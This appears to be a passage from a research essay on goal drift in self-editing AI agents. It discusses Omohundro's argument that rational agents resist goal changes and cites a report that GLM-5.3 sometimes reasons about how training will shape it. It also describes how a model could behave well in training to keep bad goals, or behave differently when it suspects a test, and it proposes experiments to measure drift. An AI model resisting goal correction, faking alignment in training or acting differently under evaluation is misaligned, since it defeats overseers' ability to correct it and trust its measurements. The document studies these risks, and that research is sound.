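So far, no agent has tried to control where the drift leads. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently rational agent would. Such an agent judges a proposed edit by its present goals. It will usually reject an edit that it expects to change its successor's goals, because it expects that successor to do less for the present ones. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent facing a change that would make it enjoy burning books. He allowed for exceptions, such as a change of goals that makes an agent's threats more credible.

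If the argument holds, better foresight should make goal drift smaller and easier to forecast, because successors would keep the goals they inherit. That would be reassuring only if the original goals were good. The agent would also need to have reasonably stable goals, control its own edits and foresee their effects. Those effects are hard to foresee when traits are correlated in ways that nobody has measured. For example, an agent could approve an edit that makes it faster without realising that the edit also makes it less honest.

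Protecting goals within each lineage would not stop the population's goals from drifting. Suppose 90% of agents have goal A, 10% have goal B, and every agent passes on its goal perfectly. If agents with goal B leave 20% more copies, they become the majority after about 12 generations. In the Price equation, perfect protection removes the transmission term but leaves the selection term. Selection would also continue to favour whatever an evaluator with the wrong target rewards, and Lo and Zhao find that extra search only speeds up this error.

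There is some evidence that current models consider how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts that the researchers reviewed at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce an action and make it more likely in future. In some cases it took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

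This is weaker than the behaviour Omohundro described. The transcripts came from standard evaluations, so they show GLM-5.3 reasoning about training, but not that this reasoning changed what any model learned. In the examples, the model also appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to obtain rewards during reinforcement learning. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later.

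Such reasoning would make forecasts less reliable even if the goals were stable. An agent that suspects a neutral run is a test might edit itself differently there, and the measured operator bias would then poorly predict its edits elsewhere. Højmark and Newman recommend that researchers look for this reasoning throughout training as well as in the finished model.

### Comparing random and model-guided drift

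None of these experiments varies the operator while keeping selection the same, so they can't settle whether model-guided edits make goal drift more predictable than random ones do. The market experiment could be adapted for this purpose, with three operators acting on the same starting prompts:

- a random operator that deletes, duplicates or swaps sentences, or inserts sentences from a fixed pool
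- a language model that rewrites the prompt without seeing any scores, as in the original experiment
- a language model that also sees the parent's scores and tries to improve them

Each operator would need runs with selection and neutral runs, with the same number of replacements in both. The researchers should also match the operators' average edit sizes as closely as possible. Otherwise, a difference in predictability might only mean that one operator makes larger changes. Before starting the runs with selection, they would use the neutral runs to estimate each operator's bias and the correlations between traits, then publish a forecast of the direction, size and spread of change in each trait. The forecast would include some traits, such as honesty, that play no part in selection.

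Ten runs per operator would be too few to compare the spread, because one standard deviation would have to be about twice the other before a standard test could rule out chance. With 40 runs per operator, a ratio of about 1.4 would be enough.

Agents that edit themselves would need one more measurement, because their operator changes as they evolve. Researchers could save the agents from the tenth generation, start new neutral runs from them and compare their bias with the first generation's. If the two biases were similar, a forecast based on early measurements might remain useful for some time. Otherwise, researchers would have to repeat the neutral runs as the agents evolved.
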